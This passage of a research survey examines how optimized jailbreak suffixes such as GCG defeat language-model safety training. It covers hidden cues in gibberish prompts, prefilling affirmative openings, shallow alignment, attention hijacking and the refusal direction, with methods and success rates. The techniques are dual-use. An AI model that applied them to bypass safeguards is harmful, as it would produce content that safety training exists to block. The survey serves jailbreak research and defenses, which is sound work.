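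These striking cases are all free vectors, so they are weak evidence about strings that a person can type. The token suffix that Zhao and colleagues describe produced bullet points on 78.6% of harmless prompts and had an attack success rate of 77.8%, about the same as the best of 1,000 GCG suffixes (76.7%). They suspect the suffix picked up the bullet points from its training data, since many harmful requests call for step-by-step instructions. They admit that not every suffix produced a style they could see, and they don't report what share did.

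To check the suffixes' effect, researchers compared the model's last internal state for the prompt alone, for the suffix alone and for the two together. With 20 exclamation marks as the suffix, the combined state had a correlation of 0.99 with the prompt's state and 0.01 with the suffix's. With GCG suffixes made for individual requests, the correlations were 0.57 with the prompt's state and 0.73 with the suffix's. So a GCG suffix strongly affects the state from which the model starts its reply. It might do this either by conveying a message or by disrupting the computation.

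Wang and Qi (2025), in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, found similar patterns in token suffixes that they had optimized as jailbreaks from the start. They changed the GCG loss so that the target tokens with the highest loss count for more. The weight of token i is

wᵢ = exp(Lᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(Lⱼ/α)

where Lᵢ is its loss and α controls how uneven the weights are. The tokens that gain most turn out to be ones like "Sure" and "step", which belong to the format of the answer and not to its topic. This helped suffixes optimized on a single request to work on others.

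Wang and Qi list four suffixes that each drew one format from a model across different harmful questions. The most successful, which worked on 96% of new questions, contains the word "Theorem" and produced replies laid out as a theorem followed by numbered steps. Another, containing "ListItem steps", produced numbered lists. In these cases one can see which part of the suffix the format came from. The steps are unsurprising because the target replies all included "follow these steps" and the loss favored such words. But none of the targets contained a theorem, so that format must have emerged from the search because it helped, or at least did no harm. Wang and Qi selected these four examples from a study of more than 250 suffixes per model, and it would be useful to know how many of the rest had a recognizable format.

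### What models do with gibberish

Studies of optimized strings outside jailbreaking are useful here because they often include better controls. *Talking Nonsense* (Cherepanova and Zou, 2024; this is James Zou, not the Andy Zou who introduced GCG) used GCG to search for 20-token prompts that would make a model output an exact text. A quarter of the 800 target texts were harmful strings from AdvBench, and the rest were Wikipedia sentences, news headlines and lines from corporate emails. The prompts contained only the optimized tokens, with no request. On Llama-2-7B, the search succeeded for 40% of the Wikipedia sentences and 55% of the harmful strings.

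The prompts have some order, although they look like noise and their perplexity was as high as that of random tokens. Cherepanova and Zou estimated how uncertain each token is given the one before it, and the prompts fell about a fifth of the way from random strings to natural text. On average, about two of the 20 tokens came from the target text. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often included "wiki" or "Wikipedia", which appeared in none of those targets, and some prompts for headlines included "news" or "title". These tokens seem to affect what sort of document the model produces. A reader who didn't know the target could guess the sort of document from them, so they are good examples of hidden cues, though not of cues to ignore safety training.

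Cherepanova and Zou also mapped the model's last internal state for each prompt. The optimized prompts formed a cluster separate from both random strings and natural prompts. The separation from random strings is almost guaranteed, since the last state determines the next token and only the optimized prompts were chosen to produce a particular one. The separation from natural prompts is more informative, because those prompts asked the model to repeat the target sentence. They were meant to lead to the same output as the optimized prompts, yet the model reached it from a different state. On Llama-2, the optimized prompts made the target more probable than the natural prompts did. For harmful strings, the average loss was 0.48 nats per token with optimized prompts and 2.5 with natural ones, equivalent to per-token probabilities of about 62% and 8%. Safety training may account for some of that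 gap, but a large gap also appeared for Wikipedia sentences (0.60 against 1.9). So even where a plain instruction exists, the search can find a prompt that works better on the model and that no one would recognize as the same instruction.

The gibberish prompts are fragile. Removing or replacing one token stopped more than 70% of them from working, changing two stopped more than 90%, and removing the punctuation stopped 97%. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language are much less fragile, as Shen and colleagues showed by paraphrasing them. This seems at first to be strong evidence that the gibberish doesn't work through its meaning.

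This deserves only limited weight, however. A slight drop in the probability of one word is enough to make a model miss an exact text, whereas a jailbreak only has to get the model to comply. Meaningful text can be fragile too. For example, deleting the punctuation from a computer program will usually break it. Rewording a string without changing its meaning also requires knowing what it means to the model. For jailbreak suffixes, *Mask-GCG* (2025) reports that about 83% of the tokens have a high impact and that pruning can shorten the suffix by 7.5% without reducing its success rate.

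### Evil twins and unnatural languages

Other researchers have searched for garbled versions of prompts whose meaning they already knew. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took ordinary prompts, collected 100 replies to each from Vicuna-7B, and used GCG to look for another prompt that made those replies as probable as possible. They measured the difference between an original prompt p* and its twin p by

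d(p*, p) = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)]

over replies to the original. Zero means that the model treats the two prompts identically. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending in "of stars efect", with a difference of 4.4. GPT-4, which saw the same 100 replies and had to guess the prompt, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. The gibberish was a closer match to the original than a sensible English question.

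The string mentions stars, though, so it was not pure gibberish. The twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". A reader who doesn't know Hungarian would take "két" for noise. The models were trained on text in many languages and on a lot of code, so a person who can read only English will underestimate how much of a string the models can interpret.

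These twins also work on other models. Of 100 twins found on Vicuna, 62 got the top rating for answering the original prompt on GPT-4, and 75 did on Gemini Pro, with GPT-4 as the judge. However, the searches for these twins started from GPT-4's readable guesses. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens found twins only about as close to the originals as those guesses. Some readable words in the better twins may therefore come from the guesses, unlike the phrase about "Sure" that Zou and colleagues found.

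Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined such prompts token by token. Their main set consists of 208 ten-token strings, each of which makes the model Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural piece of text does. They deleted tokens for as long as the continuation stayed the same, which shortened 73% of the strings, by 2.6 tokens on average. Some of the tokens are probably padding, because the search has to fill a fixed number of places.

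They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, although some token had to be there. Others were keywords with only a few substitutes, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". Sometimes a replacement changed the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled string changed the output from a description of the largest city in Arizona to one of the largest city in Canada, as one would expect if the model reads the word. Such cases are uncommon. Only about 3% of replacements changed a single word of the output, and among those, the new token was closer in meaning to the new output word only 59% of the time.

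The last token mattered most and could almost never be changed. It usually fits naturally with the first word of the continuation, even when no other neighboring tokens in the string ever occur together in ordinary text. Jailbreak suffixes can't work in quite this way, because chat template tokens separate the suffix from the reply. Only one model in the study, OLMo-7B-Instruct, was instruction-tuned, and Rakotonirina and colleagues could shorten just 27% of the strings for it, so padding may be less common in attacks on chatbots.

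The same tests on the natural prompts gave similar results. On average, 61% of the tokens in a natural prompt could be deleted without changing the continuation, but shuffling the remaining tokens ruined it, as it did for the garbled strings. The model seems to treat both kinds of input as a set of important words in a rough order, with many others it doesn't need. If so, the contrast between meaningful prompts and meaningless strings is less sharp for a model than for a person.

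Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough demonstration that models can extract information from garbled text, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a passage, inserted exclamation marks, and ran a GCG-like search for a string that two models would translate back into the original. They then gave the string to other models with questions in plain English. Some passages described things that don't exist, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and others were easy math problems.

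Five models that had no part in the search, including GPT-4o, averaged 98% accuracy on the invented facts with the original passages, 80% with the garbled ones and 54% with the shuffled words the search had started from. On the math problems the figures were 88%, 54% and 27%. The shuffled words are a good control, and the higher scores with the garbled passages show that the search added something beyond the passage's vocabulary that models with different training could use. Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 garbled instructions with normal answers, and the results were about as good as with the original instructions and better than with random tokens.

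Much of the information still came from ordinary words. Deleting a word that also appeared in the original passage usually changed the model's internal state more than deleting other tokens. When Duan and colleagues excluded the original words from the search, the results were much worse. The strings are therefore closer to garbled text than to a private language. The search also selected them for carrying a message, whereas GCG selects suffixes for making the model begin its reply with a particular opening. Duan and colleagues establish that a model could read a message in a suffix that looks like noise, but not that a typical suffix contains one.

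### What a fair test needs

None of these studies settles whether jailbreak suffixes work through hidden meaning, but together they contain most of the parts of an experiment that could. It would start with every successful suffix from a series of searches, since the published examples may be the most readable ones. It would compare these with random tokens, to show how often people find instructions in noise, and with suffixes from the same search with a harmless target, to show which words, such as "sentence" or "step", the search tends to produce regardless of its target.

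The interpreters, whether people or models, would have to see each string without the request or any hint of whether it works, and write down what it seems to ask for. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that people can tell which tokens matter, but those people were the four authors, who could see the output as they labeled the tokens. To test blind interpretations, a second group could try to pick the reply that goes with each interpretation from, say, ten candidates, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. Models should serve as interpreters too, since they may be able to read things that people miss.

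Another kind of blind reading uses a model's activations. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, with 1,000 for each side of a pair. They averaged and subtracted activations to get a direction for each concept, as Lu and colleagues did for the Assistant. They then measured how GCG attacks shifted activations along these directions. Counteracting the shifts in safety-related directions suppressed harmful replies without causing more refusals of harmless requests. Because the directions come from stories, nobody has to guess what a suffix means by looking at it. But a model's activations may shift toward harm-related concepts when it is about to comply with a harmful request, regardless of what made it comply, so a shift alone doesn't show that the suffix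 expresses the concept.

Finally, the experimenters would have to change the tokens that an interpretation depends on. If the suffix containing a request to explain Scotland works by giving the model a second, innocent task, then replacing "Scotland" with "Peru" should leave the success rate about the same and produce replies that include a promise to explain Peru. Deleting the whole phrase should lower the success rate more than deleting the same number of tokens elsewhere at a similar distance from the end. If the jailbreak still works without the phrase, then the model processed the phrase but the jailbreak didn't depend on it. If the jailbreak fails with "Peru", then "Scotland" had an effect that its meaning doesn't explain.

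## Does a suffix do more than make the model begin with "Sure"?

The simplest explanation of optimized suffixes is that they only make the model begin with an affirmative phrase, such as "Sure, here is a tutorial", and the model then complies because it tends to continue text consistently. If so, the suffix's content hardly matters, since any other way of producing the same opening would work equally well.

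Researchers can test this without interpreting the suffix. They can start the model's response with "Sure" themselves and see whether the model goes on to comply. They can also check whether adding a suffix still makes a difference when the response already starts that way, and whether any suffixes work when it doesn't.

### Writing the opening by hand

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its reply by putting "Sure, here is a tutorial" after the last chat template token. This needs no search and no change to the request.

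*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) compared prefilling with GCG on three open models. They tried three phrasings of the prefilled opening on all 520 AdvBench requests, and ran GCG separately on each of the first 100. Without an attack, the models refused more than 93% of the requests. Using the best phrasing for each model, prefilling succeeded on 77.1% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, almost all for Qwen3-8B and 23.1% for Gemma-7B. GCG did much worse than prefilling on all three models, and on Llama and Gemma it succeeded about as often as no attack.

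The GCG runs were weaker than the original ones, with suffixes of at most ten tokens and searches that stopped early if they made no progress, so we can't infer much from the comparison about what a good suffix can do. But the opening by itself was often enough to make Llama and Qwen comply, as the simplest explanation requires. Gemma fits that explanation less well, because it usually refused even with the opening in place.

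### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that a few words can have so much influence because safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The probability of a harmful reply *h* to a request *x* is a product:

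P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by making only its opening unlikely, without changing how likely the rest is once the opening is in place. A model trained this way would almost never start a harmful answer but would readily finish one that someone else had started.

Qi and colleagues tested whether real models are like this by running chat models and their pretrained versions on the same harmful answers. At each position, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They also prefilled refusals into the replies of the pretrained models, which had no safety training. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0%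 for Gemma.

They suggest that ordinary training methods give a model little reason to learn anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example dialogues don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model produces, so a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening to penalize.

Training can also change the second factor. Qi and colleagues made 256 examples of refusals to harmful requests. Half the time, the refusal comes after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and harmless dialogues, then attacked it again. If a suffix only supplies an opening, this training should protect against suffixes about as well as against prefilling.

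| Attack | Before recovery training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG on HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG on AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The training cut prefilling's success rate by more than 90%, while GCG kept half of its success rate on one benchmark and nearly a third on the other. This is initial evidence that suffixes do more than make the model begin with "Sure". But the training resembled prefilling much more closely than it resembled GCG. It used the beginnings of harmful answers, whereas GCG aims for "Sure, here is", and none of the training prompts contained a suffix. The model may have failed to recover from GCG attacks simply because the opening or the prompt was unfamiliar.

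Shallowness also depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way to train on pairs of better and worse replies. Averaged over three models, the staged method suppressed harmful tokens between positions 20 and 100 of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as DPO did, and the models resisted prefilling better.

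### Cutting the path from the suffix

A cleaner test keeps the opening fixed and changes only the suffix. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, did this as part of a detailed study of Gemma2-2B, a small open chatbot from Google. They ran GCG on 300 AdvBench requests separately and also kept some strings from the middle of the searches, which gave them 1,200 suffixes. Combining these with 741 harmful requests, 520 from AdvBench and 221 from StrongREJECT, made nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded replies from 0 to 1, and a grade of at least 0.65 counted as a success. (Strings from the same search are related, so there are fewer independent examples than the totals suggest.)

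The study defines a suffix's universality as the share of the 741 requests on which it succeeds. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%, even though each was optimized on a single request.

When the researchers prefilled the affirmative opening, many GCG suffixes still produced a higher success rate than a row of exclamation marks did. Both conditions had the same opening, so at least for this model, eliciting that opening can't fully explain why these suffixes work.

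To find out where the suffix has its effect, they used attention knockout. A transformer, the kind of network behind these chatbots, keeps an internal state for every token and updates it layer by layer. Information moves from one token to another only through attention, in which each token takes a weighted sum of contributions from itself and the tokens before it. Knockout sets chosen weights to zero in every layer, so that one group of tokens can no longer read another directly. (Formally, it sets the scores to −∞ before the model converts them into weights.)

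In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, Ben-Tov and colleagues cut the paths from the suffix to later parts of the sequence, one at a time. Cutting the path to the final chat template tokens restored refusal in nearly every case. Cutting the others, such as the path to the affirmative opening, only occasionally made the attack fail. The suffix evidently acts mainly through those few template tokens.

This result could still fit the simplest explanation, because the model chooses its first word based on those template tokens, and the cut might only stop it from writing "Sure". To test this, the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Sure" or, in other runs, with blanks or random punctuation. The cut still defeated nearly every attack. When they prefilled the full affirmative opening, the cut defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. Some of the surviving attacks would presumably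 have succeeded with prefilling alone.

They also ran the test in reverse with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. They made 300 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair made the same harmful request, but one had a suffix that worked and the other had a suffix that failed. They then copied what the template tokens had received through attention in the successful run into the failed run. Most of the failed attacks now succeeded, and a few more did when the researchers also copied the values for the first few tokens of the reply. The copied values include information the template tokens received from the request, so they don't isolate the suffix's contribution. But the experiment shows that the state of these few tokens is usually enough to decide the outcome.

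*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) gives a plausible reason why the tokens that open the assistant's turn matter so much. It reports that inserting these tokens into the middle of a harmful reply exposes a strong internal signal that the text is harmful, much stronger than the signal at the reply's last ordinary token. If a model's assessment of a request is concentrated at these opening tokens, an attack can prevent a refusal by changing the model's internal state there and little else.

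### How strongly the suffix takes over

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of what the last template token receives comes from the suffix. In each layer, token *i* contributes a vector

yᵢ = Σₕ aᵢₕ xᵢWₕ

Here xᵢ is the token's state from the layer below, h runs over the layer's attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation), aᵢₕ is the weight that the last template token gives to token *i* in head h, and Wₕ is a matrix fixed by training. The formula leaves out some normalization steps. The sum of all the contributions is the attention output, y. The dominance score of a group of tokens T is

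D(T) = ⟨Σᵢ∈T yᵢ, y⟩ / ‖y‖²

A token group's dominance score is its share of the output, measured along the output's direction. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the output is (4, 0) and the suffix's score is (3×4 + 1×0)/16, or 0.75. A group whose contribution points against the output gets a negative score.

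Ben-Tov and colleagues attached GCG suffixes and other kinds of suffix to the same 30 harmful requests. The other kinds were random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and forceful instructions to begin with either a greeting or "Sure, here is". The last kind is prefix injection, a worded jailbreak. In the upper half of the model's layers, the dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds, and the request's share fell sharply. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. The researchers call this hijacking.

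The measurements concern the template tokens, and the tokens of the reply can still attend to the request directly. A suffix could therefore weaken the request's influence at the point where the model would normally start a refusal, while leaving the request available for writing the answer. This would explain how the model can still fulfill the request, and name its subject in the opening, after the suffix has disrupted refusal.

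*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes a similar shift in a single attention head. With a suffix that failed, the head attended mainly to the word "exploit" in a request for hacking software, but with a slightly different suffix that worked, it attended instead to the suffix's word "YAML", the name of a file format.

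Suffixes with higher dominance also tend to work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over the 30 requests and compared it with the suffix's universality. In layer 20, the rank correlation was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation in any layer was 0.62. The relationship persisted when they measured dominance only on prompts that the model refused, so high dominance is not simply a by-product of compliance. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in rank, and dominance varied widely among failed attacks.

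The researchers tested whether hijacking causes the jailbreaks by weakening it. For any prompt, their program takes the contributions from the user's text to the template tokens, finds the 1% with the highest attention weights, and shrinks each to a tenth of its size. This doesn't require detecting or locating a suffix.

| Model | Attack success before damping | After damping | Change on MMLU, a knowledge test |
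|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 point |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The starting rate is 60% because the researchers built the test from 60% successful prompts, 20% failures and 20% borderline cases, so the important result is the fall from that rate. Ordinary performance barely changed (it fell by at most 2.2 points on a test of helpfulness), so the suffixes depend on these strong contributions far more than normal requests do. However, the suffixes came from searches on the undamped models, and a search on a damped model might find others that work despite the damping.

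Strengthening hijacking made the attack more effective. When the search also rewarded attention from the template tokens to the suffix, average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1, and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5. Together with the damping results, this is good evidence that hijacking is part of why GCG suffixes work.

It is less clear which of the competing explanations hijacking supports. Most of the analysis concerns one model with about two billion parameters, and the largest model in the study has eight billion. The dominance scores also measure how much the suffix contributes, not what the contribution represents. A suffix could produce the same score by outweighing the request with something that has no meaning to the model, as the malfunction hypothesis holds, or by conveying an instruction so emphatic that the model gives little weight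 to anything else, as the hidden-cue hypothesis holds.

Hijacking is also not unique to gibberish. Forceful written instructions have considerable dominance too, though less than GCG suffixes. A search that starts from one of these instructions begins with higher dominance and usually ends with a more universal suffix. This could mean that optimized suffixes are an extreme form of what jailbreaks written in ordinary language already do. It could also mean that anything with a strong effect on the reply must take up a large share of the attention output.

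### Replies that open with "Sure" and then refuse

Some suffixes produce the affirmative opening and still fail. Ben-Tov and colleagues group these failed attacks separately. Typically, the model offers to help and then says that it cannot. *EnJa* (2024) calls this the "regret phenomenon" and lists it as a weakness of GCG. In one example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, GCG found a suffix that gave the affirmative opening a probability of more than 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B. This was close to ideal by the standard of the search, but the model completed the reply harmlessly.

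Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw the same thing in a second experiment, where they placed optimized strings at the start of the reply. On Llama, a method with a final loss of 1.45 succeeded on 3 of 100 requests, and one with a loss of 0.55 succeeded on 71. On Gemma, both methods reached losses between 0.5 and 0.55 but had less than half of that higher success rate. Gemma often wrote the expected opening and then declared itself unable to continue. So a lower loss can be a useful guide within one model and a misleading one across models. (When they prefilled a reply for Claude Haiku 4.5, it listed some vague steps for hacking a database and then broke off, saying that it wouldn't provide real strategies.)

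A model can also comply without an affirmative opening. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reports replies that refuse in the first sentence and then answer the request. In a search on Llama-2-7B-Chat described in *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024), many of the strings tried along the way were working jailbreaks despite having higher losses. An affirmative opening therefore makes compliance more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

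Dotsinski and Eustratiadis offer two explanations of how the opening "Sure" is related to the model's compliance. The suffix may cause the model to begin with "Sure", which then causes it to answer the request. Or the probability of that opening may only indicate how inclined the model is to comply, and the search uses it to find suffixes that work in some other way. They think each explanation is true of some suffixes. One of their own suffixes contains the words "Please concatenate sure", which suggests the first.

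Other replies fit the second view better. In one, Qwen wrote that its text was encrypted with a simple cipher and that it had capitalized each sentence "as requested". In another, Llama wrote that it would give instructions in Chinese, followed by English. Neither the cipher nor the Chinese came from the harmful request, and both resemble familiar jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis infer from such replies that most suffixes encode standard jailbreak tactics. That goes further than the evidence, because these instructions, as with the suffix about Scotland, may have played no part in the jailbreak.

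### Searching without an affirmative target

If the probability of the opening is only an indicator, a search that uses a different indicator should also find jailbreaks. *ECHO* (2026) surveys attack methods and reports that most still aim for openings or other signs of compliance. But several groups have tried other targets.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* replaces the target with a judge's score for the whole reply. The search tries to maximize

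Σ P(reply | prompt) × harmfulness(reply)

over all possible replies. It estimates this sum from a few samples, and favors changes to the suffix that make the more harmful ones likelier. The usual GCG objective is a special case in which a single reply counts and the search ignores the rest. The table gives success rates on 200 HarmBench requests with the other settings of GCG unchanged.

| Model | Affirmative target | Judge's score |
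|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

The change also raised the success rate from 2% to 23% on a version of Llama 3 with a strong defense. The same judge guided the search and scored the results, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller than they look.

This method still depends partly on the affirmative opening, because the samples always include an affirmative reply as a starting point for the search. But the opening doesn't have to become very likely. In one run on Llama 3, its probability rose at first, then fell again once the model's most likely reply had become harmful, as the search moved on to a different harmful reply.

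*NonTextual Target Attack* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a safety classifier's rating of the reply, instead of a fixed opening, to guide the search for suffixes. The suffixes were 20 tokens long, like the originals. On AdvBench requests, they succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time on five open models, depending on the model and the classifier that scored the replies. GCG, run with its default settings, succeeded between 18% and 69% of the time. The size of the advantage depends heavily on the judge. For Llama 3, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the new attacks succeeded 64% of the time, against 27% for GCG with a shorter search. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the rates were 56% and 44%.

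A search without a fixed target opening can still find suffixes that make the model begin affirmatively, since that is a natural way to begin an answer. These results therefore show only that the search doesn't need a target opening. The replies that begin with a refusal and then comply are better evidence that a jailbreak can work without an affirmative opening.

Winninger and colleagues moved the target inside the model. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by the model's internal state at the last token. These were more than 95% accurate from as early as the third layer. The researchers then searched for suffixes that would make the probes classify a harmful request as harmless. This search never considers the text of a reply, and it can stop running the model at the last layer that has a probe. Its suffixes nevertheless jailbroke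 models with one to three billion parameters 80% to 95% of the time. (A variant used the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that helps determine whether a model refuses.)

Some of these suffixes were partly readable. One contains the words "responsibly" and "ecological", which a person would also associate with a harmless request. The search optimized for an internal state, not for suitable words, so the appearance of these words is slight evidence for hidden cues. The researchers don't say how common such words were.

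Attacks that drop the text target can stop a model from refusing without getting it to answer the question, which helps to explain what the affirmative opening contributes. When Winninger and colleagues tried their attack on requests about bombs, the models often discussed bombs but ended up writing computer code with a component named "Bomb". They attribute this to the probes' training data, which contained mostly hacking requests. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* reports a similar gap in an attack on Gemma-2-2B that targeted internal activations related to refusal, with GPT-5.5 rewriting the suffix partway through the search. Of 22 test replies, 15 contained no stock refusal phrase, but only 7 counted as jailbreaks. Zou and colleagues made their target text repeat the request to avoid this kind of problem.

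## Do suffixes and worded jailbreaks act on the same internal signals?

If a gibberish suffix and a role-play story change the same thing inside a model, they may not need separate explanations. Winninger and colleagues found working suffixes by searching for ones that changed an internal state, ignoring the model's reply, which hints that the two kinds of jailbreak may work in the same way. Several groups have compared jailbreaks inside the same models and mostly found that suffixes and worded jailbreaks both weaken a signal that refusal depends on. This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks, because nearly anything that stops a model from refusing would probably weaken that signal.

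### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for the signal in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and recorded its internal state, h(x), at the chat template tokens before the reply. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = average of h(x) over harmful requests − average of h(x) over harmless requests

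Let r̂ be r scaled to length 1. The product r̂ · h measures how far a state points in the refusal direction, and there are two simple ways to edit the state:

removing the direction: h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

adding the direction: h′ = h + α r̂

As a made-up example, suppose each state has only two numbers, and that harmful requests average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). The difference r is then (3, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives r̂ = (1, 0). A state of (5, 2) has a refusal signal of 5, and removing the direction turns it into (0, 2). Real states contain thousands of numbers, but removing the direction was enough to stop the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

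Describing refusal as a single direction turned out to be a simplification. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes later work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals for safety and refusals for lack of ability. The directions differed, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect. The study then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state down into a few active parts. Some parts were common to all kinds of refusal, while others were specific to one kind and shaped the style of the reply. So two attacks could lower the same overall signal by acting on different parts of it.

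Arditi and colleagues also tested how a suffix affects the refusal direction by running Qwen 1.8B Chat on harmful requests alone, with an optimized suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The optimized suffix reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless requests. The random tokens left it high, which shows that extra gibberish alone doesn't have this effect. With the optimized suffix, the attention heads that contributed most to the signal attended much less to the request and much more to the suffix, an early instance of the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured. The analysis covers only one suffix on one small model.

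### Comparing attacks inside one model

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, extended the comparison to readable attacks. They applied four methods to 400 HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. One was GCG. In another, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it succeeds. The others were AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by a genetic algorithm, and a fixed set of jailbreaks written by people. For each method, the researchers took the prompts that succeeded and averaged the change in internal state:

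shift = average of [h(request with attack) − h(request alone)]

The shifts from all four methods pointed partly against the refusal direction, and clearly more than they did against a control direction made by randomly splitting the same requests.

Yu and colleagues then reran the successful prompts while holding the refusal signal at its average value for the original harmful requests. This effectively disabled all four attacks without degrading the models' output. If an attack had blocked refusal without changing the signal, holding the signal fixed should have made no difference. They conclude that suppressing this signal is a general mechanism of jailbreaks.

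Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared a larger set of attacks, applying 26 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests. For each kind that worked well on a model, they computed a "jailbreak vector", the same average difference that Yu and colleagues used. On the four models they studied most closely, every pair of vectors had a positive cosine similarity (a measure that is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones), with averages from 0.49 to 0.66. Two control vectors, one made from Italian translations of the requests, which had failed as a jailbreak, and one representing happiness, were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors.

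If the vectors capture what makes jailbreaks work, subtracting one from a model's internal states should make jailbreaks fail, even those of another kind. Ball and colleagues tried this on 20 successful prompts of each kind, and the table shows how many still succeeded.

| Model | Random vector subtracted | GCG vector subtracted | Average over all jailbreak vectors | Same, with harmfulness component removed |
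|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 0% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | GCG too weak to use | 5% | 7% |

The vector computed from gibberish suffixes stopped every jailbreak on three models, and nearly all of these were worded jailbreaks. Vectors computed from other jailbreaks could also stop suffixes. On Qwen, nine of the eleven stopped all 240 prompts, including the 20 with GCG suffixes.

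However, the intervention is imprecise. A random vector of the same size also stopped at least a quarter of the jailbreaks, sometimes by making the answer drift off the question, and subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's MMLU score by up to 16 percentage points. The two Vicuna models and MPT lost at most 2.8 points, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the result there. Ball and colleagues didn't test GCG on the Llama models, where most of their jailbreaks rarely worked.

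### Why a shared endpoint is not a shared cause

If holding the refusal signal at its normal level stops a jailbreak, that doesn't tell us how the jailbreak works. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even a harmless request, so it should make a model refuse a jailbroken one too, however the jailbreak works. Similarly, if a fire alarm fails, ringing the bell by hand would empty the building whether someone had cut the wire or covered the smoke detector.

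The same objection applies to subtracting a jailbreak vector. If the vector points partly away from refusal, subtracting it pushes the model toward refusal, and the kind of prompt may hardly matter. The vectors are also similar partly because both teams kept only attacks that worked, meaning the model didn't refuse. If refusal depends largely on one signal, that signal will tend to be low for these prompts. The failed Italian translations lacked the similarity, as one would expect if the vectors are similar mostly because the attacks succeeded.

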